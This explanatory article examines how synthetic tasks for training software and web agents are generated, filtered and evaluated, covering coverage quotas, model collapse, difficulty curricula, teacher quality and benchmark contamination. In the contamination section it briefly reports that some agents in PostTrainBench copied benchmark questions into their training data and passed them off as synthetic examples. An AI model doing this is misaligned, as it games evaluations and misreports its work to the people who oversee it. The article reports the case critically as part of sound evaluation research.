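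Sentence embeddings compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, and instructions with similar meanings get similar lists. If $e_i$ is the list for instruction $i$, the average distance between $N$ instructions is:

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

A low value means the instructions are similar. Trabucco and colleagues instead drew a two-dimensional map of their embeddings alongside those of Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 human-written web tasks. They report that their tasks are denser and cover a broad range. The higher density is expected, because they had more than 60 times as many points to plot.

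Embeddings mainly capture the subject of a task, which may have little to do with the actions it requires. Finding a textbook on linear algebra and finding a photograph of the Milky Way are far apart in meaning, but on many sites both involve typing into a search box and opening a result. "Hide row 5" and "Delete row 5" are close in meaning but have very different effects.

Two differently worded instructions can require the same clicks. Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter, which compares wording, misses this duplication, but comparing the trajectories would reveal it. A developer can strip names and screen coordinates from the trajectories, then count the distinct command sequences that remain. This count can overstate variety because it treats a menu command and its keyboard shortcut as different even though they do the same thing.

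None of these measures shows whether people want the tasks. A developer needs a sample of logged user requests to find that out. A reviewer can find the generated task closest to each request and decide whether it exercises the same functions. The share of requests with a match estimates how much of users' demand the set covers, and the unmatched requests show what to add. With 500 requests and a 60% match rate, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

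Logs have gaps too. Search queries and support messages overrepresent what people find difficult, and they omit functions that people use without help or don't know about. New software has no logs. It therefore makes sense to use logged requests together with the share of functions that the tasks exercise, since the second measure also detects functions that no task covers and nobody has asked about.

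### More sites and more starting pages

InSTA addresses narrow coverage by using far more websites. Trabucco and colleagues began with the million highest-ranked sites in a public crawl of the web. The task-writing model rejected 85% of these sites as unsafe, requiring an account or not meant for human visitors. An agent then attempted each task for the remaining sites once, with a limit of ten actions.

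People would have trouble writing tasks for so many unfamiliar sites. In a test on 100 sites, 75% of Llama's tasks were feasible, compared with 54% of a person's, and the person did worst on obscure sites. However, the test included only one person, who could see only each site's address. Someone who had spent five minutes on each site would surely have done better.

Filtering removes most of InSTA's breadth before training. The judge was fully confident of success in only 16.7% of attempts, and further filters left 7,463 trajectories, about 5% of the original. Because each site has one task, the training data covers 7,463 sites with a single task for each.

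Explorer, a system by Pahuja and colleagues, starts from the home pages of about 49,000 popular sites. GPT-4o looks at a home page, proposes a vague task and takes the first action. After each step, it uses what it has found to make the task more specific. In one run on Amazon, "Find today's deals" became a request to proceed to checkout with a particular discounted router. At the end, GPT-4o summarises the run as a task and judges whether the actions completed it. Of 175,000 runs, 94,000 passed, at a cost of 28 cents each.

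| Dataset | Sites | Successful trajectories | Trajectories per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and Reddy | 6 | 2,322 | 387 |
| AgentTrek | 127 | 10,398 | 82 |
| Explorer | about 49,000 | about 94,000 | 2 |
| InSTA | 7,463 | 7,463 | 1 |

Pahuja and colleagues compared their data with AgentTrek's by testing two models on Mind2Web. Both started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and also trained on Mind2Web's human demonstrations. The scores are the share of individual steps that each model got right:

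| Test tasks | Trained on AgentTrek data | Trained on Explorer data |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on sites from the human training data | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| Tasks on new sites | 51.4% | 56.7% |
| Tasks in new subject areas | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Average | 53.2% | 54.3% |

An average gain of 1.1 points is weak support for Pahuja and colleagues' view that broad coverage made their agent better at generalising. Explorer does better on new sites, as we would expect if broader data help, but there is almost no difference in new subject areas, where breadth should matter at least as much. Explorer's model also trained on about 30,000 trajectories, nearly three times as many as in AgentTrek's entire set, so the amount of data could explain the gain instead.

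InSTA's results are also mixed. When Trabucco and colleagues replaced a fifth of the human training data with generated data, their agents did about as well on the human-written tests. On 500 held-out InSTA examples, these agents' accuracy per step was about two and a half times that of agents trained only on human data. The examples came from new sites but had passed through the same task writer, agent and filters as the generated training data, so they favoured the agents trained on InSTA.

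Data from very few sites can also teach skills that transfer. Lù and Reddy used only six sites, but their nine-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on basic tasks in ServiceNow, business software that wasn't in the training data. Forms, tables and search boxes work similarly everywhere. On longer ServiceNow tasks, the model improved only from 2.2% to 9.7%. They also found that additional trajectories from the same six sites helped less and less, and suggest that further gains may require more varied environments.

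### Quotas and longer workflows

Additional websites are of little use to an agent that has to learn one program. Setting a quota of tasks for each of the program's functions is a better remedy.

Without a quota, a model will cover the same functions repeatedly before it reaches the rest. If it chose at random from $F$ equally likely functions, $N$ tasks would cover an average share of:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{F}\right)^N$$

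The table compares this with a quota of at least one task per function, for a program with 200 functions. In the last column, 20 of the functions account for half of the model's tasks.

| Tasks | Quota | Random choice | Random choice with favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 63% | 48% |
| 600 | 100% | 95% | 83% |

These figures assume that each task exercises one function and that the agent can complete it. A quota should count successful trajectories, or the hardest functions will have tasks but no training examples.

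Equal quotas assign as many tasks to an obscure function as to a popular one. A reasonable compromise is to require one or two successful examples of every function and divide the remaining tasks according to user demand. MAGE allows at most two tasks per manual section but sets no minimum.

Quotas for single functions don't produce longer workflows. A program with 200 functions has 39,800 ordered pairs of different functions, most of which serve no purpose. Tutorials and user logs can show which combinations are worth including. For example, a model could receive a tutorial on monthly reports and the manual sections for each function the tutorial uses. Joining tasks automatically is riskier, since stringing subtasks together gave Ramrakhya and colleagues a worse agent than thorough exploration did.

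### Feeding generated tasks back

One cause of drift is using generated tasks as examples for generating more. If the model has written many tasks about charts, its next prompt is likely to contain some of them, and it will write more chart tasks.

Research on *model collapse*, the deterioration of models that train on other models' output, studies a stronger form of this loop. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain why rare cases vanish first. Suppose that a kind of task has probability $q$ and that the next dataset contains $M$ samples. The chance that none of them is of this kind is:

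$$(1-q)^M$$

If one task in a thousand is about pivot tables, a new set of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of including none. In the simplest case, where each round only resamples the previous one, pivot tables cannot return once they are missing. Of 100 kinds of task this rare, about 63 would remain after one round, 27 after five and 16 after ten.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text became more predictable over the generations, and later models also made errors that the original would never have made. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

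Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, error on the original stories rose with each new model. When they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, error stayed the same or fell. Error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the previous data with a generated dataset as large as the accumulated one, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

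They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replace the old, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, round $i$ adds error proportional to only $1/i^2$, so the total added error stays below 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds there are.

Accumulating data doesn't fully protect rare cases. In an experiment with face images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models trained on accumulated data still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. The equivalent in a set of spreadsheet tasks would be keeping charts and sorting but losing pivot tables.

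Theorists disagree about how much original data is needed to prevent model collapse. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, estimate the maximum amount of generated data that a mixture can contain and still avoid collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites another result in which mixing real and generated data doesn't prevent collapse.

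Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, when a model's error doubled and then levelled off, one group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another didn't, since the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the earlier reply, so the two papers are not independent.

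These studies don't involve agents, and their results apply only partly to tasks based on documents. A system that goes through a manual once has no feedback loop. Even if it goes through several times, the manual stays the same, so a section on pivot tables, for example, can prompt a new task each time. Attempting the tasks in real software also corrects some errors, because an agent can't open a menu that doesn't exist.

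The loop returns if the prompt includes earlier generated tasks, or if a model trained on one round of tasks writes the next. The tasks may then still cover the functions in the manual, but their wording and data become repetitive. A simple precaution is to use human-written tasks for most of the examples in each prompt, as Self-Instruct did. For software, these could be real user requests. A developer should also keep the original documents and generate new tasks from them instead of repeatedly rewriting the previous set.

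### Keeping only the successes

Filtering for success can cause drift after a single round. Suppose an agent attempts 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and succeeds at 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. It will complete 400 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, so 89% of the successful examples will be easy.

If a model writes the next 1,000 tasks with the same mix of easy and hard tasks as these survivors, and the agent's success rates don't change, 98% of the next round's survivors will be easy. Training would normally improve the agent between rounds, but the agent has had little practice on the hard tasks.

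In InSTA, the agent's success rate varied widely by category. It was above 50% in 22 categories, including finding contact details, opening hours and the weather, but only about 5% in the worst category. Product comparison was among the weak categories because the agent had to remember what it had read on earlier pages. Other tasks, such as opening and playing files, were impossible with its browser tool. Trabucco and colleagues also discarded runs with fewer than three actions, which removed some of the easiest tasks but didn't restore the hard ones.

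Other filters can also narrow coverage. To stop their model from scrolling too much, Pahuja and colleagues removed trajectories with more than two scroll actions. This cut the training set from 40,000 to about 30,000, and probably removed many tasks that require reading a long page.

One remedy is to retry failed tasks. The table uses the same easy and hard tasks as before, keeps one success per task, and assumes that attempts are independent:

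| Attempts allowed | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Easy share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 100% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 61% |

Another option is to set a target number of successes for each level of difficulty. Collecting 200 easy successes would take about 250 attempts, and 200 hard ones about 2,000. Discarding surplus easy examples or repeating hard ones more often in training requires no extra attempts, but discarding makes the set smaller and repeating may lead the model to memorise a few trajectories.

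All of these remedies depend on a reliable judge. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of successful attempts and 25% of failed ones. After one attempt at each of the 500 hard tasks, it would accept about 43 real successes and 113 failures, so 73% of the accepted hard examples would be failures, compared with 7% for the easy tasks. A developer who collects more hard examples should check them more carefully, perhaps with an executable verifier or by hand.

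### Matching difficulty to the learner

A developer can generate tasks at the right difficulty instead of correcting the balance after filtering. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes controlling complexity as a recurring challenge in generating data for agents. The right level also changes as the agent learns, so a fixed set may start too hard and end up too easy.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, address this by training two models together. One is the agent, and the other writes its tasks. The agent attempts a batch of $n$ related tasks and succeeds $k$ times, which gives a success rate of $\hat p = k/n$. The task writer then receives a reward of:

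$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from 50%. This reward trains the other model to find tasks that the agent completes about half the time, while a separate reward trains the agent to complete tasks.

Guo and colleagues chose 50% because, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the training signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 10%. Tasks that the agent always or never completes give no signal, which is also why MAGE drops groups of attempts with identical rewards.

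The method did steer the difficulty. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 13.8% and then stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training. Its responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks were getting harder. Longer responses are weak evidence of that, since models often write more as reinforcement learning goes on.

On a test of function calling, a seven-billion-parameter agent trained with GenEnv scored 45.8%. An agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 43.8% despite using about 3.3 times as much generated data. GenEnv also did 12.3% better than a version that kept writing new tasks without adjusting their difficulty. The second comparison is more useful because it separates the benefit of suitable difficulty from that of new tasks.

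A batch in which half the tasks are trivial and half are impossible would have a 50% success rate and earn the full reward. Measuring each task separately would reveal this, but a few attempts give only a rough estimate. Guo and colleagues' formula requires about 220 attempts at each kind of task to guarantee less than a 5% chance of confusing a 50% success rate with a 20% one. The formula is cautious, so fewer would probably be enough, but even 20 attempts per task would take a lot of computing time in desktop software.

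The reward also doesn't measure coverage or usefulness, so the task writer could end up producing only one pointless kind of task that the agent completes half the time. With a manual, a developer could use the quotas to choose which functions each task uses, and adjust only the task's difficulty. For a weak agent, the task might be to sort one small table. Once the agent can do that reliably, the next task could use a larger table with merged cells, or combine sorting with making a chart.

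## Testing whether the generated data improve an agent

A training set can be accurate, varied and suitably difficult without improving an agent. To find out whether it helps, a developer has to test the agent with and without training on the data. The results can be misleading, because the trained agent may score higher for reasons unrelated to the generated tasks.

### What to compare

Both versions of the agent need the same prompt, step limit and help at run time. If only the trained one can consult a manual, the manual may be responsible for the improvement. A weak model can also gain from almost any training in the right format, just as GPT-3 gained from Self-Instruct's many faulty examples. These comparisons separate the effects:

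| Trained agent compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The same agent without training | The data, plus the general effect of training in this format |
| The same agent trained on an equal amount of other data | What these particular tasks contribute |
| The untrained agent with the manual available | Whether training is worth more than looking things up |

An "equal amount" of data can mean the same number of examples or the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Matching the number of tokens is usually fairer, since a forty-step trajectory contains far more tokens than a two-step one.

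An agent's results can vary widely between runs, so one run is not enough. Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, developed sets of software tools for an agent and tested each set on 15 tasks in scientific programs. With one set, the agent solved 11 tasks (73%) in the first run but 7 in the second, which lowered the average to 60%.

Repeated runs remove only some of the uncertainty. Suppose a test has $n$ tasks, the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the developer runs the whole test $R$ times. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across tasks, the standard error of the average score is:

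$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\text{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{R}\right)}$$

Suppose an agent is tested on 47 tasks, and it never solves half of them and solves each of the others half the time. Its measured success rate has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points after one run and 4.3 points when averaged over five runs. More runs can't reduce the error below 3.6 points, because a different set of 47 tasks might have been easier or harder. Testing both versions of the agent on the same tasks cancels part of this error.

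The test tasks should also be new to the agent. To find out whether its skills transfer to new software, a developer needs to test it on a program that is missing from the training data. Tasks used to choose settings should not count toward the final score.

### Learn-by-Interact: examples in the prompt

Su and colleagues tested their data both as examples in a prompt and as training material. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates with different material in its prompt:

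| Benchmark | Nothing added | Documents | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.2% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| WebArena | 35.8% | 36.9% | 48.0% |
| OSWorld | 12.4% | 12.8% | 22.5% |
| Spider2-V | 8.4% | 9.2% | 16.6% |

The documents themselves hardly helped, while examples made from them added between 8 and 12 points. The examples also did better than two methods that use more computing power on each task. On WebArena, Reflexion, in which the agent reviews its failures and tries again, reached 40.4%, and Language Agent Tree Search, which explores several possible actions before choosing, reached 41.3%.

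These scores depend heavily on how the system finds the examples. Before each action, it looks for up to five examples that contain a screen like the current one. A model also writes a search query based on the instruction, the current screen and the actions so far, and the system uses it to find up to five more. When Su and colleagues instead searched once, using only the instruction, the same data raised Claude's WebArena score by 0.8 points, to 36.6%, rather than by 12.2 points. The documents were searched only in this simpler way, so the table doesn't show how much they could have helped with a better search.

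### Learn-by-Interact: training

Training helped small models more than examples in the prompt did. Codestral's score on WebArena rose from 4.7% to 9.9% with examples, and to 24.2% after training, when it was tested without examples or documents. Codegemma, a seven-billion-parameter model, rose from 3.3% to 7.6% with examples and to 14.6% after training. Su and colleagues write that the trained Codestral outperforms Gemini 1.5 Pro with examples in its prompt, but their figures support this on OSWorld (11.7% against 10.3%) and not on WebArena (24.2% against 25.6%).

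A fivefold increase is too large to be luck, even though the trained models' scores come from single runs. The lack of a control is a greater concern, because Codestral could barely operate a website before training and some of the gain may come from learning to write valid actions. The comparison with the unrewritten pairs partly addresses this, although those sets were probably smaller.

For a fixed number of tokens, short trajectories were more useful than long ones for both Codestral and Claude. With 200 million tokens of examples to draw on, Claude scored 39.4% on WebArena when the trajectories had fewer than five steps, 38.8% with five to nine steps, and 37.6% with ten or more. These gaps are small, but the order was the same in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A mixture of lengths did best, at 42.0%. The same number of tokens can hold many more short examples than long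 ones, so the advantage of short trajectories may come from having more separate instructions rather than from shortness itself.

In the held-out-site test, Codestral went from 3.3% to 12.6% when trained without examples from the target site, and to 17.6% when trained with them. This is one of the better-designed tests in the paper because the two training sets were the same size, so the five-point difference between them is a reasonable estimate of what examples from the target site add. The initial 9.3-point gain is harder to interpret because it combines web skills with the general effect of learning WebArena's format. Claude presumably had little trouble with the format, and it gained only 2.3 points from the other sites' examples.

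These figures, like those in earlier sections, come from the preprint unless otherwise stated. The preprint reports maximum gains of 12.2 points from examples in the prompt and 19.5 from training, whereas Su and colleagues' conference version reports 11.1 and 23.1. The conference version uses different agent software for WebArena and SWE-bench, and tests on SWE-bench Lite instead of Verified, which lowers Claude's starting scores. Yet Gemini's main scores are all identical in the two versions, even on the two different SWE-bench test sets, so at least some of them must come from a set-up other than the one described. The preprint is the better source here because it includes the held-out-site test.

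### MAGE's results

Yoon and colleagues ran their main comparisons five times. The task counts for Impress, Writer, GIMP and VS Code follow from the reported percentages:

| Program | Tasks | UI-TARS | UI-TARS with MAGE | EvoCUA | EvoCUA with MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | 47 | 14.5% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Impress | 47 | 38.2% | 45.4% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| Writer | 23 | 40.9% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
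| GIMP | 26 | 53.9% | 60.8% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| VS Code | 23 | 56.5% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| All five | 166 | 36.8% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 53.7% |
| Slack | 30 | 26.7% | 49.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% |

Every score rose. In statistical tests on the five runs, the probability that luck alone would produce overall gains this large on OSWorld was about 0.0004. These tests account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. Two of UI-TARS's five baseline runs and one of EvoCUA's came from OSWorld's public results, so Yoon and colleagues didn't control every run.

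Calc accounts for more than half of UI-TARS's gain on OSWorld. On the other four programs together, UI-TARS improved by about 7 points, compared with 10.5 points across all five.

The Slack test is valuable because OSWorld is so widely used that its tasks may already be in the agents' training data. Yoon and colleagues wrote the 30 Slack tasks without using the manuals, covering 15 themes such as messaging and channel management. The gains were larger on these tasks, at 22.7 and 18.7 points. But the score of UI-TARS with MAGE varied by about 12 points from run to run. A judge model also scored the attempts from their last five screenshots, so some verdicts are probably wrong.

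In all these comparisons, only the agent with MAGE had a plan based on the manual, so the table doesn't show what the generated tasks contributed.

### Training or looking it up

To separate the two, Yoon and colleagues tested UI-TARS on Calc with each part alone:

| | No plan at run time | Plan based on the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5% (five runs) | 25.5% (one run) |
| Trained on tasks from the manual | 14.9% (one run) | 34.0% (five runs) |

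Training alone added 0.4 points, consulting the manual without training added 11.1, and doing both added 19.6. Taken at face value, training on the generated tasks barely helped unless the agent could also consult the manual.

That conclusion is too strong. The 14.9% represents seven successes on 47 tasks in a single run, and the untrained agent's score varied by about three tasks between runs. Even if training without a plan really added 8.5 points, as training with a plan did, about one run in seven would still produce seven or fewer successes. UI-TARS on Calc was also an unusual choice for this test, since its gain there was nearly twice any other agent's gain on any OSWorld program.

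The evidence that plans help is stronger than a single run would provide. Yoon and colleagues also tested the trained agent once with each of nine weaker forms of guidance, such as plans based on an old manual, on random sections, or on fewer or more sections than usual. The nine scores average 23.4%, and only one is as low as the score without a plan.

However, much of the benefit may come from the larger model that writes the plans, rather than from the manual. This planner has 27 billion parameters, almost four times as many as UI-TARS, and it sees the first screenshot. In one task, UI-TARS without a plan repeated the same three clicks 16 times until it ran out of steps. With a plan that the larger model wrote without the manual, it finished in seven steps. With the manual's help, the plan used a keyboard shortcut, and the agent needed five. The good result from random sections also suggests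 that the larger model accounts for much of the gain. This may also be why MAGE's plans worked so much better than the raw documents in Claude's prompt.

The training set-up also favoured plans, because UI-TARS had one in every practice attempt. UI-TARS learned from its own attempts, whereas Codestral learned from those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger agent. Codestral improved a lot without looking up any documents, which shows that training on generated tasks can work on its own, at least when a weak model learns from a strong one.

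It makes sense for a developer with a manual and a capable planner to try plans first, because they require no training and a revised manual takes effect immediately. Adapting UI-TARS to Calc took about $80 in API fees and 95 hours on three H100s, or roughly $650 in total at $2 per GPU-hour. If the extra 8.5 points are real, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks would complete about 850 more of them, for about 77 cents each. The training would be hard to justify for an agent that performs only a few hundred tasks.

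### The teacher's part

When a small model learns from a larger one's attempts, the larger model is called the *teacher*. Lù and Reddy conclude that the teacher's quality was the most important factor they studied. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter student on data from three Gemini models:

| Teacher | Teacher's success on the generated tasks, by site | Training steps | Student's score on WebArena |
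|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69–85% | 16,353 | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45–68% | 14,859 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16–46% | 10,943 | 24.9% |

The sets differed in size, but this explains little of the difference in scores. With a newer student, cutting the Gemini 3 Pro data to about 10,000 steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points. All three sets contained only attempts that the judge had passed, so the failures it rejected can't have lowered the scores directly. But a weaker teacher completes fewer of the hard tasks, and more of its accepted attempts will be failures that the judge missed.

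The model that scored higher on WebArena was the worse teacher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 51.2%, but the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's data performed much worse. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the tasks and judged the attempts, which may have favoured it as the teacher.

Lù and Reddy's other experiments raise some doubt about whether quality is the right word. All of these used the newer nine-billion-parameter student and data from Gemini 3 Pro:

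| Training data | Score on WebArena |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Full set, 2,322 trajectories | 41.5% |
| 285 trajectories | 32.0% |
| 715 trajectories | 37.0% |
| No filtering by the judge | 37.0% |
| Teacher's reasoning removed | 33.6% |
| Teacher's reasoning cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |
| Teacher allowed to think for longer | 24.4% |

The last row shows the largest effect. Letting the same teacher think for longer only slightly reduced its own success, but the student trained on its output did 17 points worse than with the full set, and worse than with no training. Lù and Reddy suggest that the teacher did more of its thinking internally and wrote less of it down, leaving the student less to learn from. Clear written reasoning may therefore matter as much as the teacher's skill. A developer should train a small student on a sample from each candidate teacher instead of picking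 the teacher with the best benchmark score. The sample can't be too small, because 285 trajectories from even the best teacher produced almost no improvement.

Averages can also hide what a student has learned. The student's 18-point gain on basic ServiceNow tasks amounts to 60 more successes out of 330 tasks. Ordering items from a catalogue accounts for 35 of those 60, while success at filtering lists stayed at 1.7%. On the harder ServiceNow test, the student got one of the 26 impossible tasks right before training and none after. This shows no clear decline, but training on successful attempts at feasible tasks didn't teach the student to recognise impossible ones.

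### Contamination

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *contamination* as exposure to evaluation material before testing. Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the task.

Learn-by-Interact has a problem of this kind with SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report from GitHub and asks it to fix the code. Su and colleagues had no manual for this, so they generated practice tasks from the Python files in SWE-bench Verified instead. The agent therefore had examples based on the same code that the test would ask it to repair, although an agent can read that code during the test anyway. The benchmark also takes copies of the same projects from different dates, so a later copy may include the fix for an earlier bug. Su and colleagues don't describe any check for this.

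The rise from 51.2% to 60.0% is therefore a fair estimate of what a company might gain by preparing an agent for its own code, as long as no fixes leaked, but it doesn't reliably indicate how the agent would do on unfamiliar code. SWE-bench Verified has other problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and that leading models could reproduce details of solutions word for word when given only a task's identifier.

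Training tasks may not be independent of a benchmark even if they use different code. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, notes that SWE-smith, a method for generating coding tasks, used a SWE-bench Verified problem as an example of style. Tasks can also overlap without anyone looking at the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues found working tutorials for 31% of OSWorld's tasks, and a model that reads one of those tutorials may write nearly the same task.

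Developers therefore have to compare the finished tasks with the test. The simplest check is to search for word sequences that appear in both. *WorkBorne* (2026) searches for shared 13-word sequences in the instructions and all 15,485 trajectories, including the agents' reasoning and the tools' outputs. Searching the trajectories is sensible because an agent may come across a test answer while browsing. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 tasks with 3,251 test items. When a simulated user reveals a request gradually, it compares the whole request, since checking only the opening message might miss a match.

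Rewording defeats this kind of check. *SHELF* (2026), which presents a generated benchmark for library cataloguing, cites work in which a model trained on rewritten test items went undetected. Embeddings can catch some rewording, but a developer needs to know what similarity score indicates a copy. *AssetForge* (2026) calibrates its check with known cases. An exact copy scores 1.00, a copy with changed names 0.97, a copy with synonyms 0.94, and an unrelated task 0.54. The highest score in its baseline comparison is 0.92, so a reworded copy can score only slightly higher than a task that is similar but not copied.

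*Agent-R$^2$* (2026) compares how similar test prompts are to the training instructions with how similar they are to each other. In GDPval, one of its benchmarks, test prompts have an average similarity of 0.43 to the nearest training instruction and 0.46 to the nearest other test prompt. This is reassuring about the set as a whole, but a few copies would barely change the average, so a person should read the closest pairs.

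Developers who let an agent build the dataset also need to inspect the agent's code. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can train other models, some agents wrote benchmark questions into their data scripts and passed them off as synthetic examples.

### Keeping the task writer away from the test

Agashe and colleagues built an originality review into task generation. They needed 30 practice tasks in the style of OSWorld V2, a harder successor to OSWorld, and 50 in the style of ScienceBoard, a test on scientific programs. The work was divided among several models:

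1. A coordinator, GPT-6 Astra, decides what kinds of task are still missing.
2. An author, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a task from the application's documentation, the design requirements and summaries of the tasks accepted so far. It can't see the official tasks or their checking programs.
3. A separate copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the task. It compares the purpose, operations, dependencies and final product with those of the official tasks.
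4. The coordinator rejects designs that overlap. For other faults, it sends the author specific corrections, for up to two rounds, without revealing anything about the official tasks.

Comparing what tasks require, rather than how they are worded, can catch a copy even if every name and sentence has been changed. It is just as important to hide the official tasks from the generated task's author. Telling the author why a task was too similar to the test would also reveal something about the test.

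The review may miss similarities that the author also overlooked, because the author and reviewer are the same model. Hiding the benchmark also can't remove what a model remembers from its training, which may include ScienceBoard because it has been public since 2025.

The final scores are less well protected than the practice tasks because they include tasks used to choose the agent's tools. Agashe and colleagues developed the tools on the practice tasks, then chose the best set by testing each on 15 official tasks from each benchmark. Those 15 make up 14% of OSWorld V2's 108 tasks and 9% of ScienceBoard's 169. In one series of experiments on OSWorld V2, the chosen tools solved 4 of the 15, compared with 1 for the starting tools. On the full benchmark, both sets solved 21 of 108, although the chosen tools earned more partial credit. The advantage on the 15 tasks was probably mostly luck,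 and scoring only the other 93 would have shown this more clearly.
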